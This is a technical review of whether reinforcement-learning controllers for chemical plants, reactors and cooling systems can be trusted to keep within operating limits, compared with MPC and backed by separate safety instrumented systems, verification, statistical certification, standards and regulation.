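In extra runs where even the MPC could not keep to the limit, the networks alone exceeded it by 1.2 to 1.4 times as much as the MPC did when demand was familiar, and by 10 to 24 times as much when it was unfamiliar. The networks with the check did no worse than the MPC in either case. Every run broke the limit, so a count of failed runs would not have shown these differences.

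An MPC can also perform worse on a new plant, particularly if its limits are soft. Chen and colleagues ran their MPC on 48 new buildings. With hard limits, its average comfort loss was 0.59 thousandths, compared with 0.16 on the training buildings. With the slack weight that had worked best on the training buildings, the loss rose from 0.16 to 1.10. With a smaller weight, it rose from a seemingly tolerable 1.04 to 44.75. The shadow price of comfort varies with the building and the climate, so a weight that exceeds it in one building may fall below it in another. Chen and colleagues ran only MPC on the new buildings, so the test does not show how the learned policies would have performed there.

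### Thinner evidence from chemical plants

Comparisons on chemical processes are less complete. Pan and colleagues compared a constrained policy with an MPC that had no back-off. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) tested PID, MPC, and penalised and constrained policies on simulators of papermaking and the Tennessee Eastman process, but it mainly measures how often a controller approved for use turns out to be unsafe. *MPCritic* (2025) reports that, in the worst cases, a learned MPC broke its limits less often than a learned policy. None of the studies described here tests a penalised policy, a constrained policy, a filtered policy and an MPC with an imperfect model on the same chemical plant.

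One older result, described in the survey by Bloor and colleagues, favours learning. Petsagkourakis and colleagues trained a policy for a batch bioprocess on an approximate model, then continued training it on the true process. The policy outperformed a nonlinear MPC because it coped better with uncertainty and model errors. But it had also learned from the process itself, and the MPC might have improved too if engineers had refitted its model to the same data.

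Using a penalty can reduce production, as it did in an older study from Shell. In *Real-time Optimization of Industrial Processes using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Stolte and colleagues trained policies to choose steady operating points for a simulated set of catalytic reactors, with 52 adjustable variables and limits on 228 outputs. In their first version, some operating points that broke the limits still earned high rewards, so they had to filter those points out afterwards. The best remaining point produced 8.84 tonnes a day, compared with 9.35 for a conventional optimiser.

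The researchers then used a penalty that grew during training, and tested the policy on 30 catalyst conditions it had not seen in training. Its median production was 9.04 tonnes a day, compared with 9.33 for the optimiser. The policy had left some of the permitted feed unused. When the researchers divided this feed among the reactors by hand, the median rose to 9.18 tonnes, closing about half the gap. The study covered only steady operation, so it did not test whether the policy could stay within a limit when disturbances affected the plant.

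### What a simulation cannot show

Simulation is a good way to look for rare violations if researchers run enough of it. To show with 95% confidence that a controller breaks a limit less than once in ten years, they need about 30 years of simulated operation without a violation. The 500 familiar runs of the nuclear reactor total 2.7 years, and the 50 runs of the *PC-Gym* reactor total less than a day.

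More simulation does not help with events that the simulator leaves out, such as a drifting sensor or a sticking valve. When the controller and the simulated plant use the same equations, the results also leave out model error, one of the main reasons for a back-off. Muraccioli and colleagues saw the effect of such omissions with their walking robot, whose filter prevented every violation in simulation but not on the real machine.

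## Whether separate plant protection makes controller guarantees unnecessary

Many engineers would say that the alarms and the safety instrumented system, not the controller, should prevent an accident when a disturbance missing from the simulator pushes a real plant past a limit. On this view, a controller needs only good average behaviour.

Plants already rely partly on separate protection rather than controller guarantees. HSE describes process control systems as serving mainly economic purposes, and most industrial MPC products had soft output limits. Under the first edition of the process-safety standard IEC 61511, from 2003, engineers may not assume that an ordinary control system has a dangerous failure less often than once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. A mathematical proof about the controller does not let them assume a lower rate unless they build the whole control system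 to the standard. Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009) reproduces this edition. A second edition has since appeared, and IEC's *Functional safety* (2020) explains the changes.

### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

Supporters of this view can point to learned controllers already in service. At the ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a distillation column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators had to keep the column's liquid level steady while saving steam by using as much waste heat as possible. They adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, because neither PID loops nor more advanced conventional control had coped with changes in the weather.

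The automation company Yokogawa supplied a learned controller for a chemical plant in a project that began in August 2020. Yokogawa (2022) reports that engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained a policy on it with a reinforcement learning algorithm called FKDPP. They compared the policy's choices with past operating records, including records of problems, and then with live data. Operators spent six months reviewing the policy's recommendations and manually entering the ones they accepted, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article.

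The policy then moved the valves itself for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Nobody had to take over, and all the product met its specification. Some operators were nervous. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a plant employee recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for almost a year, while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the column used 40% less steam than under manual control, and that ENEOS Materials agreed to adopt the controller formally. In 2026 Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said the controller had run for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

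The plant kept its existing protection active throughout, including alarms and the interlocks that block potentially hazardous actions. Fixed rules limited what the policy could do, and operators could return to conventional control at any time. Sakura said that the AI "was never the only safety barrier", and a plant employee mentioned the safety instrumentation when explaining why the team had no worries.

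All these figures come from the vendor and its customer, and they omit most of the information needed to compare limits. The plant's staff say that the policy controls the level to within 5% of the target and that they would like 2%, but they do not say how often the level leaves that range. A professor at the institute that helped develop FKDPP calls reward design the key to reinforcement learning, but none of these accounts specifies the reward. The steam saving is relative to human operators, so it does not show how a well-designed MPC would have performed.

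It is also unclear how long any one policy has been in service. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. According to the staff interviews, a new version started in April 2022, after a shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns, but four years of service divided among several policies is weaker evidence about each one than four years of service by a single policy.

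### The Fadhili gas plant

Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia uses the same algorithm in its acid gas removal unit. The unit uses an amine solution to remove carbon dioxide and poisonous hydrogen sulphide from natural gas, then heats the solution with steam so it can be reused. Several learned controllers run the unit together.

Yokogawa (2025) trained the controllers on a simulator, assessed their reliability, and connected them to the plant's existing control system to use its safety functions. The rollout had three phases, each covering more of the unit, until the controllers ran the core process. Engineer Live's *AI agency* adds that the simulator tests covered the controllers' behaviour near operating boundaries, and that the plant's safety and interlock functions remained intact.

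Yokogawa reports that the unit used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, ran more steadily and needed much less manual intervention. These are early vendor figures, and the detailed evaluation was still under way in October 2025. Neither account describes the reward, how often the unit crossed a limit, or whether the number of trips changed. The change in trips would be the most useful figure for judging how much the controllers depend on the plant's protection.

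### Cooling systems with published limits

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that controls the air-cooling units of a large commercial data centre. In a room with 11 units, it sets 11 fan speeds and 11 water valves. The researchers trained it on historical operating data because they considered an accurate simulator too hard to build.

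Their reward subtracts amounts for fan power, valve opening and high temperatures. For a temperature T in the aisle that supplies cold air to the servers, and a safety threshold ρ, the penalty is

β ln(1 + e^(T − ρ))

This is a smoothed version of a proportional penalty. Far above the threshold, it grows by β for each degree. It is 0.69β at the threshold and still 0.05β at 3 °C below, so the policy has a small incentive to keep the temperature some way below the threshold. How far below depends on how β compares with the weights on energy use. In 2,000 hours of tests in the data centre, the policy used 14% to 21% less cooling energy and, according to Zhan and colleagues, violated no safety or operational constraint.

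*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that handled limits separately from its reward. The controller, developed at DeepMind and Google, ran the chillers of a university campus and of a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes it sampled 100,000 combinations of settings and used neural networks to predict, for each one, the energy use and the values of 24 quantities that had limits. It discarded combinations predicted to break a limit, with a margin for uncertainty, and chose among the rest.

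Small violations were acceptable, but Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get specific penalty values for them. They also considered it impossible to guarantee that future measurements would stay within limits, so their method keeps measurements within those limits only if its predictions are right. The building's own control system still checked every action and could change it. Energy use fell by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other, compared with the existing rule-based controller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the rule-based controller took over whenever the learned controller found no safe action.

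An earlier system for Google's data centres, described in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), had similar protection. It checked each action against the operators' list of constraints, and the local control system checked it again. The company reports average energy savings of around 30%. The survey does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning because it lacks a public primary source, although Luo and colleagues describe their own algorithm as similar to it.

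### What a clean record can establish

These deployments show that learned controllers can run real equipment behind conventional protection, but they provide much less evidence about rare failures. If violations occur at random at a constant rate, t years without a violation show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/t per year.

For the data centre's 2,000 hours, that upper bound is 13 violations a year. For the Yokkaichi column, it is 31 takeovers a year based on 35 days without one, and one problem every 16 months based on four years without one. The four-year record is the most informative, but it covers only problems that ENEOS Materials attributed to the model, which may not include every time the plant needed its protection.

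### Protection for rare demands

The main objection to relying on plant protection is that engineers design it for rare use. They call each occasion on which a safety function has to act a demand. If demands are rare, the accident rate is approximately

demand rate × probability that the function fails on demand

Suppose a safety function fails once in 100 demands. With one demand every ten years, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years. If demands rise to one a year, accidents become ten times as frequent, about once in 100 years, even though the protection is the same.

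IEC 61511 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). A SIL 1 function fails on between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 demands, and each higher level is ten times as reliable. If demands came once a year, returning to one accident in 1,000 years would require a function that fails only once in 1,000 demands. To achieve that, engineers might have to add a second sensor or shutdown valve, or test the equipment more often.

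*Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) gives an example in which a safety function opens a valve to relieve pressure in a flare system. As demands rise from 2 to 20 a year, the permitted probability of failure falls from 0.005 to 0.0005, and the requirement rises from SIL 2 to SIL 3. With a single sensor, logic unit and valve, the interval between tests would have to fall from about 14 weeks to 10 days. Lundteigen and colleagues consider such frequent testing unrealistic, partly because the tests themselves wear out the equipment.

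Alarms reduce the number of demands, but not reliably. HSE puts the typical chance of an operator failing to respond correctly at one in ten, so ten excursions a year would still cause about one demand a year. The failure rate could be higher if a learned controller moves valves in unfamiliar ways, because operators may find it harder to tell when something is wrong.

### When demands become frequent

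Multiplying the demand rate by the fraction of time the protection is out of action overestimates accidents when demands are frequent. King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* gives the example of a safety function that fails dangerously once in 25 years on average and is tested once a year. A failure stays hidden for about half a year on average, so the function is out of action 2% of the time. At 100 demands a year, the multiplication gives two accidents a year, which is impossible if the protection fails only once in 25 years.

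King's corrected formula for a single-channel function is

accident rate = λ(1 − e^(−DT/2))

where λ is the function's dangerous failure rate, D the demand rate and T the time between tests. With King's values, the two calculations give:

| Demands | Simple multiplication | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| One every ten years | one accident in 500 years | one in 513 years |
| One a year | one in 50 years | one in 64 years |
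| Ten a year | one in 5 years | one in 25 years |
| 100 a year | two a year | one in 25 years |

This upper limit gives supporters of plant protection a better argument. Once demands are frequent, a worse controller hardly changes the accident rate, because almost every failure of the protection already leads to an accident. Engineers can then design for the protection's failure rate and ignore how often it has to act.

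King describes an oil and gas project whose engineers had expected few demands on the pressure protection of a flare drum, but staff with experience of similar plants estimated about 22 a year. A bursting disc and a rupture pin valve backed up the safety function, so SIL 1 was enough.

A plant can therefore tolerate a poor controller if engineers design its protection for one. But existing protection may be inadequate if a new controller triggers it more often. In the table, moving from one demand every ten years to ten a year makes accidents about 20 times as frequent. Lundteigen and colleagues also point out that, at SIL 2, the standard requires redundant equipment only for functions with more than one demand a year. Each extra trip also brings another risky shutdown and start-up.

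Good average behaviour does not ensure that a controller will rarely trigger the protection system. Of the two reactor controllers compared earlier, only the one that spent far less time above its limit would trip the plant.

### Why protection has to be independent

Multiplying the two rates also assumes that whatever causes the demand does not disable the protection. Suppose the one-temperature reactor uses the same thermometer for its controller and its trip, and the thermometer sticks at a low reading once in 50 years. Because the reactor seems cold, the controller keeps heating and the trip does not act. This fault alone causes an accident about once in 50 years, even if the multiplication gives one accident in 1,000 years.

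The standard therefore requires engineers to keep an ordinary control system separate enough that it cannot compromise the safety instrumented system. If the failure of a sensor or valve could both create a need for protection and disable that protection, the two systems may share it only after an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. Engineers must also look for less obvious common causes of failure, such as material that plugs both a relief valve and a sensor.

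Independence applies to software too. A fault in the control functions, or access to their programming, should not be able to cause a dangerous failure of the protection. A learned controller should therefore be unable to change a trip setting or bypass a trip.

Under these rules, a run-time filter that uses the control system's sensors and computers is part of the control system. It may prevent many demands on the separate trip, but unless engineers build it to the standard, they can claim only that it reduces risk by a factor of less than ten. It cannot replace the trip, no matter how good its proof is.

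### Running closer to the limit

A controller can also place more demands on the protection system without any fault. Suppose a reactor trips at 105 °C, and sudden upsets raise its temperature by at least 6 °C once a year and by at least 8 °C once every ten years. An old controller aims for 97 °C and a new one for 99 °C, and both keep the reactor at or below 100 °C under ordinary disturbances. Upsets would trip the reactor about once every ten years under the old controller and about once a year under the new one. The new controller also earns 2 pounds a minute more, or about a million pounds a year.

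If we ignore the ordinary disturbances during an upset, the old controller causes a demand on the safety function every ten years and the new one causes one every year. If the safety function fails once in 100 demands, the expected time between accidents falls from 1,000 years to 100. The new controller has a strong guarantee for the 100 °C limit, but it covers only disturbances of up to 1 °C and therefore not the upsets that cause trips.

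The same applies to MPC, whose main economic benefit comes from running closer to limits. But when an MPC engineer raises a declared limit from 97 to 99 °C, a safety engineer can see the change and recalculate the demand rate. A policy trained with a penalty may move its target whenever somebody retrains it at a new product price. Gamble and Gao restricted their data-centre system to a narrow operating range and planned to widen it later. In a process plant, each widening would be a reason to review the expected demands.

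IEC 61511 requires engineers to record the expected sources and rates of demands and compare them with what occurs in operation. These expectations can be rough. Process Online's *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance* describes a refinery heater whose designers assumed a demand about every 30 years, based on past experience and planned maintenance. That experience may not apply once a new controller runs the heater.

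Monitoring would eventually reveal the change. If demands came once every ten years on average, as engineers expect, the chance of two or more in the first two years would be less than 2%. But by then the plant would have run for two years with too little protection. Engineers could find out sooner by also recording how close the plant comes to its trip limit.

Some limits have no separate trip to enforce them, so the plant has to rely on the controller and its operators to stay within them. In the Yokkaichi column, for example, an unsteady liquid level can spoil the product long before it endangers anyone.

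For limits that have a trip, the safety analysis requires good evidence that demands on the trip will be as rare as the protection's designers assumed, not proof that the controller will never cross its operating limit. HSE accepts operating experience from similar applications as support for a control system's failure rate, so service records could provide this evidence for learned controllers. Showing that demands occur less than once in ten years would take about 30 years with one column. It could take three years with ten similar columns, provided they had no demands and all ran the same policy under comparable conditions.

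## What an auditor can read and check

A plant can't wait years for a service record before approving a new controller, so somebody has to judge it from its documentation and tests. That person is often a safety engineer or inspector who had no part in training the controller.

### Five questions for each design

The table compares the designs as ways of holding the reactor's 100 °C limit.

| Question | MPC | Penalised policy | Constrained policy | Policy with filter | MPC with learned parts |
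|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the limit? | controller settings | training code | training code, with a budget | filter settings | controller settings, unless training can move it |
| Who can change it, and does a log show the change? | engineers and operators; yes, if the plant logs edits | whoever retrains the policy; only if the plant keeps training records | as for a penalised policy | engineers; yes, if the plant logs edits | engineers, and perhaps the training algorithm; needs both kinds of record |
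| Can an auditor see when it was active? | yes, from the optimiser | no | no | yes, from the corrections | yes, from the optimiser |
| Can anyone explain a move afterwards? | yes, by solving the problem again | only roughly | only roughly | the correction, but not the proposal | yes, with the parameters in use at the time |
| Can engineers check compliance before start-up? | in simulation, or by proof if the model error has a known bound | in simulation, or by proof for small networks | as for a penalised policy | by proof, if the filter's model is right | in simulation, repeated after each update |

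The change control that HSE expects for alarm settings can also cover a limit in an MPC or a filter. For a retrained policy, recording the new reward is not enough, because two runs with the same reward can produce very different controllers, as Bo and colleagues found. The plant therefore has to record which network is in service and which tests it passed.

### Explaining a move

*Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* (Elnawawi, Siang et al., 2022) lists process models, measurements over time and optimiser solutions among the data that MPC systems store. An engineer can use these data to solve a past control problem again with one thing changed. Suppose the reactor was at 98.5 °C, the declared limit was 99 °C and the controller heated it by 0.5 °C. If solving the problem without the limit gives 2 °C of heating, the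 limit explains the difference. The limit's Lagrange multiplier also shows its cost, in this example 1 pound per degree in that minute.

Engineers can also rerun a policy network and get the same action, but the network contains no limit that they can remove. They can raise the temperature reading and see the network heat less, but this doesn't tell them whether it is responding to the 100 °C limit or to something else from its training. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* adds that a policy's action, unlike an MPC's plan, gives no information about later decisions.

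Operators have much less time than auditors, and a complete record may not help them. In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) analysed what operators need to know to work with MPC. They found that the displays of the time, which spread tables of numbers over several pages, did not effectively help operators monitor the controller or diagnose problems. They designed a new display instead of a new controller.

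Garg and Srinivasan (2024), in *Potential for Explainability in Industrially Deployed MPC*, describe an operator of an upstream unit whose MPC moves valves to control variables downstream. The operator may think a correct controller is faulty and switch to manual control. Garg and Srinivasan propose explaining the MPC's decisions with a method that works on any kind of model, including a neural network. For operators, then, MPC may be only a little easier to understand than a learned policy. The operators at Yokkaichi who phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI had much the same complaint as the MPC operators described by Forbes and colleagues.

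Ranjan and Kaisare, in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control*, found few studies that measure the difficulties operators have with MPC, and rely on Forbes and colleagues for the reasons operators switch it off. They built a simulated plant with two reactors and a separator to study these difficulties. The simulation logs every keystroke and mouse click while a person supervises the MPC, and researchers can add eye trackers.

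### Thresholds that a network need not meet

An auditor can read the required level from the threshold in a CMDP, which resolves the objection of Ramirez and colleagues that a weighted sum never includes that level. But the threshold is a requirement given to the training algorithm, and the finished network may not meet it. Schoellig and colleagues class CMDP constraints as soft, and they list no built-in guarantee for reinforcement learning without a plant model.

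No controller could have avoided every violation in the heated house in Brussels, but an auditor who read only the violation budget of zero would have expected none. The budget is useful mainly as a standard for testing the finished network.

### Correction logs and the model behind them

A filter can record each proposed move next to the move it allowed. An entry for the reactor might show a temperature of 98.5 °C, a proposal of +2 °C and a correction to +0.5 °C. The auditor can see that the limit was active and that it reduced the move by 1.5 °C. If corrections become more frequent, the policy or the plant has probably changed.

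The log can look normal while the filter's model is wrong. If the reactor's disturbances reach 1.5 °C instead of the assumed 1 °C, the filter keeps correcting proposals to 99 °C as before, even though the reactor now exceeds its limit. The auditor has to calculate each disturbance from the record:

w = T(next minute) − T(now) − u

A single value outside the range from −1 to +1 °C disproves the assumption. With disturbances of up to 1.5 °C, a third of all minutes would give such a value, so the error would show up almost at once.

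This calculation can't detect a thermometer that always reads half a degree low, because the same error affects both temperatures and cancels out. The log would show nothing wrong even when the reactor reached 100.5 °C. An auditor would need a second thermometer or a calibration record to find the fault. An MPC needs the same checks because it relies on the same kind of model and the same instruments.

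### Proving that a network keeps to a limit

Formal verification tries to prove that a finished network obeys a rule for every input in a given range. In the reactor, the rule is that T + u must be at most 99 °C for every temperature up to 100 °C. Many policy networks consist of units that add up their weighted inputs and output the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. One such unit is enough to control the reactor:

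u = 2 − max(0, T − 97)

An exact verifier treats the unit's two cases separately. Up to 97 °C, the unit outputs zero, so u is 2 and T + u is at most 99. Between 97 and 100 °C, u equals 99 − T, so T + u is exactly 99. These cases cover the whole range, so a reactor that starts at or below 100 °C stays at or below that temperature, provided that the equation and the disturbance bound are right. If training had put a factor of 0.9 in front of the maximum, T + u would reach 99.3 at 100 °C, and the verifier would report that temperature as a counterexample.

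Every extra unit can double the number of cases. The largest policy networks in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* had 100 units, which allows up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) cases. Verifiers can rule out many cases without examining them, but the general problem is NP-complete, and every known exact method can take an extremely long time on some networks.

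Faster methods calculate a range of possible outputs for each unit. Between 97 and 100 °C, the unit's output lies between 0 and 3, so u lies between −1 and 2, which gives an upper bound of 102 for T + u. The true maximum is 99. The estimate is too high because it adds the network's move at the lowest temperature to the highest temperature. Cutting the range into slices of 0.01 °C lowers the estimate to 99.01 but takes 300 slices. The polymerisation reactor in the recipe study has ten state variables, and 300 slices of each would make about 6 × 10²⁴ combinations. Practical verifiers therefore combine the two approaches and divide the range only where the estimate is too loose.

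The reactor is also easy to verify because checking one step is enough. On most plants, engineers first need a safe set, or they must follow the network and the plant together over many steps while the errors in the estimated ranges build up. A proof about the network depends on a plant model and a disturbance bound, as a proof about a filter does, and engineers must repeat it whenever they retrain the network. A proof about a filter covers every policy behind it, so if a plant has a filter, verifying that is probably the better use of effort.

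### Approving policies by statistics

Statistical certification does not try to cover every state. It estimates how often a procedure for approving policies will approve an unsafe one. DEPLOY-RL, the procedure that Jang and colleagues tested on their papermaking and Tennessee Eastman simulators, starts from a written deployment contract, which specifies:

- the mix of operating conditions, which in their tests was 70% normal and 30% stressed by problems such as sensor noise, delays and sticking valves
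- the highest acceptable probability that the policy fails under those conditions, here 5%
- the permitted rate of wrong approvals, here 10%
- a fallback controller, such as PID or robust MPC

An auditor can read this contract and dispute it, even though the network itself remains unreadable. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Simulate the policy under different stresses, about 150 times on average. A statistical model predicts the policy's score under untested stresses. The search favours stresses where that score is uncertain or close to the pass mark, and those that the contract makes likely.
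2. Feed a summary of the results to a neural network, trained on 200 other policies, which gives a risk estimate p between 0 and 1.
3. Calculate a safety margin q from 500 further policies, using fresh simulations to establish which of them are unsafe. An unsafe policy's shortfall is 1 − p, and a safe policy's is zero. The margin q is the smallest value that covers the shortfalls of about 90% of the policies.
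4. Approve the policy if p + q is at most 0.05, and reject it if p alone is above 0.05. Otherwise abstain and run the fallback controller.

The rule can approve a policy only if p and q are both at most 0.05. An approved policy that is unsafe therefore has a shortfall of at least 0.95, which is far above q. If the new policy comes from the same source as the 500, its shortfall exceeds q at most 10% of the time, so at most 10% of candidates can be both unsafe and approved.

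That 10% is a share of all candidates, so if the rule approved only half of them, a fifth of the approved policies could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also applies to a long series of approvals and gives no separate assurance about the one policy a plant wants to install.

The same margin applies to every policy, which can make the rule very strict. If 50 of the 500 policies were unsafe and had risk estimates below 0.95, q would exceed 0.05 and the rule could approve nothing.

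In the tests, 4.4% of the policies that DEPLOY-RL approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best rival in the main comparison. DEPLOY-RL approved or rejected the policy in 88.6% of cases, and the rival did so in 79.8%. When Jang and colleagues adjusted the methods to decide 85% of cases, the gap narrowed, with unsafe shares of 4.8% for DEPLOY-RL and 7.2% for the closest competitor. The option to abstain did the most to reduce wrong approvals, which rose to 16.4% without it.

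Abstaining has its own risk, although Jang and colleagues treat it as only reducing performance. Robust MPC, the type of controller used as the fallback, had a failure rate of 11.2% by their measure.

Their definition of failure also allows some limit violations. Each policy starts with a score of 1 and loses points for its violation rate, its worst outcomes and its recovery time, weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It fails when the score drops below 0.8. A controller that let its reactor exceed 100 °C in 5% of minutes would lose only 0.025 points for its violation rate. An approved policy may therefore cross a limit regularly, and a plant that wants to bound violations would have to change the score.

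The assumption that the new policy comes from the same source as the 500 is hard to meet in practice. Jang and colleagues produced the 500 by combining 18 training configurations with 28 random seeds. Engineers usually train many policies and install the best, as in several of the studies described earlier, rather than pick one at random. Jang and colleagues list this kind of selection as one violation of the assumption.

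The contract also has to match the plant. When operating conditions differed from the contract by 10%, wrong approvals rose from 4.4% to 7.2%. At 30% they reached 19.4%, which regular recalibration reduced to 9.2%. These results all come from simulation, so Jang and colleagues recommend checking the simulator against the plant and first running an approved policy in shadow mode, where it calculates moves without making them. Operators at Yokkaichi took a similar precaution by reviewing recommendations.

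### Standards for AI and functional safety

Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report. It offers a way to classify AI but sets no binding requirements. Its usage levels depend on how close the AI is to a safety function:

| Level | Use of AI |
|---|---|
| A | inside the safety-related system |
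| B | only in developing that system |
| C | outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | separated well enough to have no effect on it |

The report's example of level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. A learned controller that runs a reactor closer to its trip raises that rate, even if the trip has its own sensor and valve.

A second scale describes how far engineers can apply existing safety standards to the technology. In Class I, they can apply the standards fully. In Class II, they can fill the gaps with additional methods, and in Class III, they know of no adequate methods. According to the report, deep learning models are more likely to belong to Class II or III. The report offers no accepted way to reduce the risk of Class III technology sufficiently at levels A to C, but the usual methods are enough at level D.

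The evidence engineers need for a policy network therefore depends on its classification. If they can show that the network has no effect on the safety function, they can follow existing practice. If it might change the demand rate, they have to show that it belongs to Class II, and they could use verification or a run-time filter as part of that case. At levels A to C, the report also allows training only before operation, because a controller that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. This would exclude the supervisor of Bo and colleagues, which retrains its policy between control actions.

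A successor that sets requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. The British standards body BSI says it is needed because existing functional safety standards do not comprehensively cover AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. According to DIN's German project page, *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 will include the use of conventional safety functions to protect a system that uses AI. The plants at Yokkaichi and Fadhili operate this way. Part 3, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

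### European law

Two European laws cover AI in safety roles, but neither seems likely to apply to most of the controllers described here. The AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, in critical infrastructure this means AI intended as a safety component in six listed uses. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* lists these uses as digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The list does not name refineries or chemical plants. Even in a heating network, a controller that only saves energy, while a separate system provides protection, would probably not count as a safety component.

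Operators who are covered also have more time to prepare. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that already have their own safety legislation, the duties now start on 2 August 2028.

The Machinery Regulation starts to apply on 20 January 2027, according to a paper published by the Northern Ireland Assembly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes it as the main technical framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The AI Act would have imposed its own requirements on these systems directly, but the amending law left that to the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) requires the European Commission to add the AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation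 through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change, arguing that workers need AI whose failures investigators can trace. How much the change weakens workers' protection depends on what the Commission writes. Either way, a learned controller that optimises production and leaves protection to a conventional trip would mostly fall outside the regulation's AI requirements.

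### Official guidance for plant operators

The guidance closest to an auditor's questions is voluntary. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) comes from the US cybersecurity agency and eight other agencies in seven countries. Operational technology means the computers and networks that run physical equipment. The agencies ask operators to:

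- log the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity distinct from those of users and other machines
- define safe operating bounds, and thresholds at which the plant returns to control without AI
- learn in which states the AI can fail
- limit the AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop

Operators can meet the first two requests with any of the designs, because the log and the bounds can be kept outside the network. The last request conflicts with the purpose of many learned controllers. A person can review a valve change every 15 minutes, but a controller that acts every minute leaves little time for approval. CISA and its partners warn that problems with such systems can escalate before operators notice them.

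The agencies acknowledge that an audit trail of AI decisions may be hard to produce even where regulations require one. They also find that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and they call it an open question whether tools for explaining neural networks are good enough for industrial equipment. Their detailed example of monitoring, which includes an audit trail, is for a system that recommends maintenance and can only read plant data. Logging everything that system reads and recommends may be enough, because people decide what to do next. If a policy moves valves itself, the same log would record its actions but not which limit, if any, constrained them.
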